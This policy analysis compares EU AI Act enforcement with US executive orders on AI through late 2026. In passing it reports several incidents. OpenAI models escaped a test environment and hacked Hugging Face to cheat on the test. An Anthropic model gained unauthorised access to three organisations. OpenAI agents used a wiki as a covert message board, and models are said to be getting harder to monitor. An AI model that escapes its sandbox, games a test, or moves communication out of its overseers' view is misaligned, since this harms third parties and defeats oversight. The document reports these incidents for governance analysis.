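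The Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The panel must give reasons for the alert. The AI Office may then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Act's enforcement powers took effect just after an incident of the kind they were meant for. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on the test.

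The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. On 26 August Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

Virkkunen described two sets of questions. In the first, some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give outside testers and how they monitor a model's use after release. The second set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

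It was unclear at first whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Virkkunen said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. In September, the Commission would not say whether either company had received one. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent requests to both because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and a separate case where an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

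Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine, and no national authority was known to have fined anyone under the Act. The closest thing to an official test of the models came from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. It had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

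#### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers an escape during testing. A company could argue that the escape falls under the Act's exclusion for development work before release.

The Commission has two good replies. First, Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling it. Second, the exclusion ends once a model is on the market, and Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as a flagship. The company's argument is stronger for a model it has never released. If the courts accepted the argument, the AI Office would have little power over some of the most capable models during the months when their developers know least about them.

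### Is enforcement weak?

Critics say that the AI Office has too few staff, that member states are late, and that regulators have to rely on what companies tell them.

#### Staff

Critics most often quote the figure 36, the number of people in the unit that Stan describes as exercising the new powers. That is roughly right for one team but too low for the whole effort. According to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team.

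Even 72 people are a small staff for reading the answers of more than 30 companies, some of which employ thousands of engineers. The July amendment also added the AI systems of the largest platforms to their work. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and it can bring in outside experts for evaluations.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible advice for a small regulator, since a serious failure at one of those companies could do far more damage than a missing document at a minor one. However, smaller providers could then ignore their duties for years without anyone noticing.

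#### Member states

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would be their single point of contact for market surveillance. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had done so, according to the European Parliament's think tank, as cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). More may have done so since.

The delay matters less for high-risk systems, because most duties for them do not start until December 2027, but it already matters for prohibited practices and deepfakes. The AI Office can check whether OpenAI marks its output, but a national authority has to deal with a consultant who hides that a campaign recording is fake. In a country without a working authority, that consultant faces little risk of enforcement under the Act. The Commission has responded that member states must appoint their authorities and give them enough resources, which is legally correct but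 does not close the gap.

#### Relying on companies' word

In November, several civil society groups wrote to EU leaders saying that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. According to Uuk, they asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results and to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

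Two incidents support their concern. According to 高, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so the complaint may be about timing.

The second case was also about timing. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, which its leadership had reportedly known for weeks. Two days later, Cornelißen recounts, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. The Act requires such reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days for model providers, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was late.

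The Commission can fine a company 3% of its turnover for a misleading answer, but this deters lying only if the AI Office has a realistic chance of discovering the lie. Whistleblowers could help, and so could testing the models under Article 92. The lack of any announced evaluation is therefore a bigger weakness than the lack of a fine.

#### The Commission's defence

Regnier rejected the idea that the Act is toothless. "The AI Act is fully enforced", he said on 11 September, adding that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. His claim of full enforcement is an exaggeration, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. Another official told Soares that the AI Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with providers. That approach can get information quickly from companies that cooperate, and the AI Office made formal requests when it found the voluntary documents insufficient.

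Some of the pressure on the Commission is political. The AI Office is part of the Commission rather than an independent regulator, and the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission has not yet had to decide whether to fine an American company under the AI Act.

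Four months without a fine is weak evidence either way. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first formal investigation, into X, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. But AI companies release new models every few months, so a case that took two years would probably end after the model was no longer in use.

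## How far could the executive order bind companies, and how much of it was carried out?

Biden's order could bind companies only through existing statutes. It used the Defense Production Act for reports on large models and computing clusters, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for reports on foreign cloud customers. The Commerce Department collected reports from major developers in 2024, but it never finalised the rules that would have made either kind of report a regular requirement. The rest of the order relied on advice, voluntary agreements and government purchasing to influence companies.

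### Where a president's power over companies comes from

Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* explains that an order has no force of law if it rests on neither a statute nor the Constitution. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills, which no statute allowed. Truman had seized the mills to keep them running during the Korean War.

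The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president regulate transactions with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. Biden told Congress in the White House's *House Document 118-75* (2023) that he was acting under an existing emergency, which President Obama had declared in April 2015 over foreign cyberattacks.

This was a fairly secure basis for the cloud rules, because the statute expressly allows the government to demand records and reports about such transactions. A wilful breach can be punished with a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. But the statute did not apply to an American company that trained a model on its own chips, so Biden needed the DPA to cover those companies.

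### The case for using the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. Its best-known powers let the president put the government's orders ahead of other customers' and direct scarce materials to defence. Biden's executive order used neither power. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that section 4.2 relied on a much milder power to gather information.

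That power is broad, because the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the president require reports from any person "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the DPA. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes obtaining information for studies of how well American industry can support national defence. The DPA also defines national defence broadly, to include military and energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer systems.

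The Commerce Department connected AI to this definition in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI models and will need the most capable ones to keep up with foreign rivals. Officials therefore need to know which American companies are building such models, whether the models are reliable enough for equipment whose failure could kill people, and whether an enemy could tamper with them. Tests for dangerous abilities matter, the department said, because the country must prepare for adversaries who use the same technology.

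Much of this resembles the surveys that Commerce already runs under the DPA, which ask companies about their suppliers, research and finances. The demand for test results is harder to justify, because whether a chatbot can help a beginner make a virus has little to do with what the defence industry can supply. That part of the argument depends more on the words "homeland security" in the definition.

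### The case against

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that section 4.2 went beyond the DPA. Mehra, then a Yale law student, wrote the paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. In Mehra's view, the president may collect information only to administer the DPA, which exists to ensure the supply of goods vital to defence. Presidents had mostly used it for tangible needs (Truman for war production, Ford for the Alaska oil pipeline, Trump and Biden for vaccines), whereas AI was not in short supply.

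Mehra also cites a 1996 case about an order by President Clinton, in which the judges discussed the need for a clear link, or "nexus", between an order and the purpose of the statute behind it. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political significance. Mehra thinks the AI reports might count as such a matter, because preparing them could be expensive and legislators in 45 states introduced AI bills in 2024.

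Part of this argument relies on the wrong passages of the order. To show that the reports had no real link to defence, Mehra quotes the aims of reducing bias, protecting workers and labelling AI content, which come from the order's opening section and general principles. The reports required under Section 4.2 covered theft by sophisticated attackers, software exploits and biological weapons, which are much closer to the DPA's definition of national defence.

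The point about cost is also weak. Commerce estimated that its rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, and that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If all 15 reported, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months' work for one person, which is trivial for a company that can afford such a model. The 1996 case also does little to support Mehra's argument, because the judges struck down Clinton's order for conflicting with labour law.

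Mehra's argument about purpose is stronger. Officials probably wanted the reports mainly to understand the dangers of AI and decide whether to regulate it, and Congress did not write the DPA for that. A sceptical judge might have regarded the department's examples of tanks and missile launchers as a pretext. Even so, the DPA's power to collect information is so broad that the government would probably have won, at least on the questions about security and training plans. Mehra accepts that a president could lawfully require companies to disclose weaknesses that foreign adversaries might exploit.

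Republicans called the reporting duty "overreach" at the time. But in February 2026, Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the DPA's much stronger production powers against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein notes that Biden's order had made it harder for the company to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all.

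### Why no court decided the matter

No company is known to have challenged the reporting duty in court. A lawsuit would have cost far more than a report, and leading developers had already promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models and share information about risks. The Defense Production Act protects confidential information that companies report from publication, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

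Outsiders had even less opportunity to challenge the reporting duty. American courts hear cases only from people whom a rule actually harms, so a critic who had received no demand for a report could not have sued. A challenge was most likely after Commerce issued a final rule, but it never issued one. Trump then rescinded the order, which removed the instruction behind the duty.

### What happened to a company that refused

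A company that wilfully refused to report risked prosecution under the DPA, which carries a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. By comparison, the EU can fine a company with a turnover of €50 billion up to €1.5 billion for breaking its rules on general-purpose models. The American fine would be trivial for a company of that size, though its executives would take the risk of prison seriously. The government could also ask a judge to order the company to answer, and if it still refused, it would be in contempt of court, a much stronger threat than the fine.

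Only the government could enforce the duty. Under section 13(c) of the text published in the Federal Register, the order created no right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party" against the United States, its officials or "any other person". Presidents routinely include this clause in executive orders. It meant that a civil rights group could not use the order to sue an agency that missed a deadline, and someone harmed by a model could not use it to sue a developer that had hidden bad test results.

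Despite the clause, a company could still have sued over a demand that the DPA did not authorise. Its argument would have relied on the statute, not on any right in the order.

### The reporting duty in practice

On 26 January 2024, two days before Commerce's deadline for the reporting duty, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as building or planning potential dual-use foundation models. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), the department used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results". Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* says Commerce had initial answers from major developers and providers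 of computing power by September.

#### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed to replace this survey with regular reports. Every quarter, a company would have had to email the bureau if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to do so within six months. The same duty would have applied to anyone acquiring a computing cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second. The bureau would then have sent questions on the subjects in section 4.2 and on any other safety or national security concern. The company would have had 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up question.

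A company planning to start a very large training run on 1 August would have had to notify the bureau by 15 April, because that notice covered plans up to 15 October. If the bureau had sent its questions a week later, the answers would have been due by 22 May, ten weeks before the training began. But if the company had decided in late April to start in May, officials might not have heard about it until the next notice, on 15 July. The company would not have needed permission to start in either case.

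After its project ended, a company would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to declare. This would have made a new project harder to hide, because the company would have had to lie to the government rather than just keep quiet.

The proposal also counted one multiplication followed by one addition as two operations. This matches the usual formula for training compute and would have stopped companies from halving their totals by counting the pair as one. The proposal raised the minimum network speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and it left models trained mainly on biological data for a separate survey.

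The rule would have covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. A French company that trained its model in France would not have been covered, even if millions of Americans used the model. The AI Act reaches further because it regulates a product, whereas Commerce was studying American industry. The DPA's wording on industry studies supports nothing broader.

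The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. The range is strangely wide for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, though the bureau may have been protecting confidential answers. The thresholds could also have kept the number low. Morrison Foerster's lawyers expected some companies to build models just below them, as the chipmaker Nvidia had designed chips just below the limits in American export rules.

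The public could comment on the proposed reporting rule until 11 October 2024, 25 days before a presidential election in which Trump had promised to repeal the order. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. No final version followed. The rule on foreign cloud customers, which Commerce proposed in January 2024, was also unfinished when Biden left office.

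### NIST's guidance on generative AI

Most of what the order produced for companies was advice. NIST, the federal standards body, published its *Generative AI Profile* on 26 July 2024, the day it was due. The profile supplements NIST's 2023 general framework for managing AI risks. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including invented answers, help with weapons, leaks of personal data and the copying of protected works. It suggests about 200 actions, down from more than 400 in the April draft, such as testing how often a model makes things up and planning how to shut a system down.

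A hospital buying a chatbot could use the profile as a list of questions for the seller. The order did not require anyone to do so, but other lawmakers can give such guidance legal force. For example, a Texas law in effect since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own breach through an internal review and substantially follows the profile or a similar framework.

NIST also published advice on writing secure software for generative AI and a draft guide on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. The draft mattered because, under section 4.2, companies were supposed to report the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. It was still unfinished when Trump rescinded the order, so the government could compel companies to report their test results but had no final standard for the tests.

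### The AI Safety Institute and its agreements

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST to test advanced models and develop better ways to measure their dangers. The order does not mention the institute, and Congress had passed no law to establish it, so it had no power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

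On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies promised to give it access to major new models before and after release, and the institute would suggest safety improvements in cooperation with its British counterpart. The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published reports on both by the end of the year. The American testers got past the Claude model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

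The agreements let officials run their own tests, whereas the reporting duty in section 4.2 only let them read about the company's tests, which might have been too easy or too few.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer. Google and Meta, for example, did not sign. A company that expected an embarrassing result could also decline to take part. The EU's AI Office can insist on an evaluation but had announced none by early December 2026, whereas the American institute had published two within four months of signing its agreements.

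### The government as a user of AI

A president has much more power over federal agencies than over companies. The White House budget office used that power in memorandum M-24-10, issued on 28 March 2024, the order's deadline. Every agency had to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days, and most had to publish a list of their AI uses each year.

Agencies using an AI system in ways that affected people's rights or safety had to adopt minimum practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using it. They had to assess the system's likely effects, test it in realistic conditions, get an independent review and monitor it afterwards. If it affected people's rights, they also had to look for discrimination, consult affected groups and offer a way to appeal.

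A federal agency that used a chatbot to help decide benefit claims would have had to check whether the chatbot made more mistakes about some groups than others, tell people when AI had contributed to a rejection, and normally let them ask a human to reconsider. If the agency could not do this in time, it would have had to switch the chatbot off. The order gave officials no such direct way to stop a private company from using AI.

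An agency's chief AI officer could waive a required practice if it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, and the budget office could extend the deadline by up to a year. Agencies also decided which of their own uses were risky. In December 2024 they reported more than 1,700 uses and classed 227 of them, about 13%, as risky. An agency that wanted to avoid the work had some room to do so, because there was no outside regulator to correct it.

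#### How purchasing rules reach vendors

Because agencies buy much of their AI from private companies, the order told the budget office to recommend how agencies should apply the minimum practices to that AI and independently check sellers' claims. It also called for a way to align government contracts with the guidance.

An agency cannot assess a chatbot it has bought unless the seller explains how the underlying model works and how well it performed in tests. The agency can require this information in the contract, and a company that refuses loses the sale. A company that knowingly lies to get paid can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, which for a large contract is a far greater risk than the DPA's $10,000 fine.

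The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, so many companies would accept such terms. Some would then offer the same documents to private customers, since they had already written them. But the terms have no effect on a company that does not want the government's business, such as a start-up selling a "nudification" app.

Biden's budget office did not publish detailed purchasing rules until autumn 2024 (memorandum M-24-18). The rules applied to new contracts that agencies put out to tender from late March 2025, two months after Biden left office.

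### How many tasks agencies completed

According to the White House, agencies met every deadline. It reported in January 2024 that all the 90-day tasks were complete, and in July it reported the same for the 270-day tasks in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the July announcement covered 17 tasks, including two that agencies had finished more than three months early. A year after the order, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) put the total at "more than one hundred in all".

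Academic researchers tracking the order line by line listed 150 requirements, some without a deadline. They judged progress from official documents and media reports, but also from White House fact sheets and agencies' own statements, so their tracker was only partly independent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, provided a better check. In 2024 it examined 13 tasks on management and hiring and found that agencies had completed them all.

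This was a great improvement on earlier efforts. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined 45 requirements in two of Trump's first-term orders and a 2020 statute. They could confirm from public information that agencies had met only some of these requirements, fewer than 40%. Short deadlines, public fact sheets and a coordinating White House council probably helped Biden's order do better.

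However, completing a task did not always achieve much. The order required Commerce only to propose rules for cloud companies, so the task was complete once the proposal appeared. The White House counted the proposal among its achievements, according to Digital Watch's *White House releases fact sheet on key AI actions*, but no cloud company ever had to file a report under it. Similarly, the National Security Council completed its task in July 2024 by giving Biden a draft memorandum on AI, which he did not sign until October.

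Outsiders could not judge some of the other work because agencies did not publish it. The unpublished work included the full risk assessments for critical infrastructure, which would have been useful to attackers. In Axios' *AI executive order hits 1-year mark* (2024), an advocacy group said that agencies had spent the year "drawing up guidelines, memos, and reports". The White House's count is therefore good evidence that officials worked hard and on time, but weak evidence that anyone outside the government had to change anything.

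### Which measures had practical effect

| Measure | Force over companies | Position when Biden left office |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of large developers | Compulsory under the DPA | Major developers had answered |
| Quarterly reports | Compulsory once final | Proposal only |
| Reports on foreign cloud customers | Compulsory once final | Proposal only |
| *Generative AI Profile* | None by itself | Published |
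| AI Safety Institute's tests | Voluntary agreements | Two companies signed, two models tested |
| M-24-10 | Indirect, through contracts | In force for agencies |

M-24-10 had the clearest legal effect, but it applied to agencies rather than companies. The survey was the only measure aimed at companies that was compulsory, though the institute's tests probably taught officials more about individual models than the survey did. Trump's June 2026 order also relies on developers to provide access voluntarily before release.

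It is hard to say how useful the survey was, because the answers are confidential and the government never announced any action based on them. Officials may have learned a good deal about companies' security and plans. But the quarterly reports would have become much more valuable from 2025, when companies began releasing models above the general threshold.

Biden could have avoided some of this loss. Commerce took more than seven months after the survey to propose a permanent rule, which left little time to finalise it before the election. Trump's officials could still have repealed a final rule, but they would normally have needed another public procedure to do so, whereas they could abandon a proposal without one.

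## How easily could each be amended or repealed?

In 2023 people often predicted that the AI Act would last because it was a law, but that the next president could scrap Biden's executive order. Trump did revoke the order on his first day back in office. The Act is still in force, but in July 2026, after eight months of work, the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, just before most of those duties were due to start. By then Trump had brought back some of the order's functions in a weaker or more secretive form.

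### What it takes to undo each

A president can revoke an executive order by signing another one, without a vote, a public consultation or a stated reason. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts overturn a federal agency's change of policy if the agency explains it badly, but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under that law.

The EU can amend or repeal a regulation only through the procedure it used to pass it, which involves the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. In the Council, at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must agree. Four governments can block a change if they represent more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy represent about 47%, so they can block a change with any one other government.

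Some parts of the Act are easier to change. The Commission can by itself adjust the compute threshold for systemic risk or revise the list of high-risk uses, unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a few months.

### The rescission of Biden's order

Executive Order 14148 revoked 78 Biden administration actions, listing the AI order in one line. In the Federal Register (2025) text, that line comes between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section has complaints about diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules but no mention of AI.

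The revocation ended Biden's instructions but did not undo what agencies had already done. Trump therefore told his domestic and economic policy advisers to review all actions taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them where appropriate.

Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which dealt only with AI. It called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", according to the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Three presidential advisers had to immediately review everything done under Biden's order, according to the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Agencies then had to suspend or revise whatever conflicted with the new policy. The budget office had 60 days to rewrite its two memoranda on how agencies use and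 buy AI.

| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reports from developers of the largest models | Ended |
| Budget office's memoranda | Replaced in April 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed in June 2025, with a new mission |
| NIST's *Generative AI Profile* | Still available as voluntary guidance |
| Biden's separate order on AI data centres | Revoked in July 2025 |

The new memoranda kept much of the old system. Agencies still needed a chief AI officer and an inventory of their AI uses. They still had to test "high-impact" systems before using them, monitor them afterwards and let people appeal. But the memoranda gave agencies until April 2026 to adopt the safeguards, and they dropped the specific duty to look for discrimination. An agency that used a chatbot to help decide benefit claims, for example, no longer had to check whether the chatbot made more mistakes about some groups of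 people than others.

The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department told it to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to examine foreign AI systems, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Voluntary testing continued, and in 2026 the department announced new agreements with leading developers to test models before release (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

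Legal form alone does not explain which orders survived the change of president. Biden signed the data-centre order six days before he left office, and Trump could have revoked it as easily as the main AI order. Both presidents wanted more data centres, and Trump left the order in force until 23 July 2025, when he replaced it with his own order on the subject, according to the notes to the US Code reproduced by Counsel Stack.

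### Trump's order against state AI laws

After Biden's order ended, California passed a law requiring large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the order's threshold, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar one. In 2024, while the order was still in force, Colorado and Illinois passed laws on AI in decisions such as hiring.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law, so he used indirect methods. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them.

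Trump could revoke Biden's executive order with one line, but only Congress could pass a law overriding state AI laws such as California's, and it had been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, after which Congress would have to renew the measure, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

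### The June 2026 order

Trump's own policy on advanced models changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House drafted an order on voluntary government review and invited technology executives to watch Trump sign it on 21 May.

The ceremony was called off about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already on their way. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow American companies in their race with China. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. That is a long time in an industry where, as one critic of the draft pointed out, six models had recently come out in three months.

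Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how the review should work:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
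3. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

The order states that none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

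#### Compared with the 2023 order

The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks in the new order and notes that some resemble tasks in Biden's. It also describes a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

| | 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks for agencies | More than a hundred | Nine |
| Which models | Those above a published compute threshold | Those that pass a classified level of cyber ability |
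| What developers provide | Reports on training, security and tests | Access to the model itself |
| Legal force | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Main dangers | Biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Who decides which models count | Secretary of Commerce | Director of the NSA |
| Software flaws | Trials of AI to find flaws in government systems | A clearinghouse with industry to find and fix flaws |
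| Federal hiring | AI specialists of many kinds | Cybersecurity specialists |
| Military and intelligence uses | Separate memorandum | Separate memorandum |
| Workers, bias, copyright, labelling | Tasks on each | None |

The 2026 order is better partly because officials learn more by testing a model than by reading the developer's own report. It is also better aimed, because a test of hacking ability should catch small models that are very good at hacking but fall below a compute threshold.

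The review's weaknesses are that developers can decline to take part and that it mainly covers hacking. A model that could help a beginner make a virus but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, whereas Biden's order specifically covered biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service adds that 30 days may be too short to find some risks. It also notes that the order provided no new money, although the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse it was supposed to set up.

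### Does the voluntary review work as licensing?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the controls forced the models out of public access and showed other developers what might happen to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

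Later that month, CNBC reported that officials were also deciding which companies could use new models early (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these companies themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

The denial is legally correct. A company that released a model without offering it for review would not break any rule in the June order, and the export controls came from a different power. In practice, few leading developers would refuse a request from a government that had just shut a competitor's models out of the market. Still, the case for calling this licensing relies heavily on two episodes within a month, and even the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The evidence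 supports the narrower conclusion that the government can delay a major American model when it wants to, but not that every developer needs permission.

Other critics think the order is too weak. An article in Just Security argues that the order's main flaw is its failure to make review mandatory, because a voluntary scheme cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound". This criticism is compatible with the complaint about licensing, since informal pressure works on a few famous companies that need the government's goodwill but has little effect on a small start-up or a developer that publishes its model weights from abroad.

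The developers publicly welcomed the order. Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right", and OpenAI promised early access to its covered models, according to Lawfare. But PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by late June some people in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation. This is understandable, since Biden's order only required the largest developers to fill in reports.

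#### A secret framework

The administration had finished the detailed rules for the review by 3 August, when an official confirmed this to CBS News without describing them (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The rules were still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so outsiders did not know which models they covered or whether a company in the scheme could still share a model with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two pieces are not independent support for the licensing claim.

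In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that groups on both the left and right asked for the rules to be published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out when it previewed them. Large companies could plan around rules that their smaller competitors had not seen.

Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most regulation, because a published test of hacking ability would help people build hacking tools. But that is a reason to hide the test questions, not the procedure or companies' rights under it. Anyone could use simple arithmetic to check a model against Biden's threshold, but a developer cannot check its model against a classified one, and will find it hard to challenge a decision whose criteria it has never read.

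Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the May draft partly because they expected having no order to be worse. They argued that officials would then get access to models through back channels, on terms that varied from case to case. The order has since come, but it has not removed that problem because its rules are unpublished.

#### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a two-page safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all three. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements.

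The accord asks for more internal checking than the voluntary promises Biden obtained in July 2023. It also says turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

### How the EU postponed its own law

In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Lufthansa and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause or grace period. On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties.

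Fazlioglu reports in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The process took 250 days, which is fast for the EU, as the original Act took more than three years.

| High-risk systems | Start date in the 2024 text | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
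| Listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Because of this timing, a firm that sold hiring software could not know until the deal in May whether its duties would start in three months or in nineteen. Careful firms had to prepare for the earlier date, and so spent money that careless firms saved by waiting.

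#### The reasons for the delay

The official reason was that technical standards were not ready and many member states had not set up the bodies that supervise or certify high-risk systems. The Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn such terms into technical specifications. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the law. According to the European Parliament and Council, these delays made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

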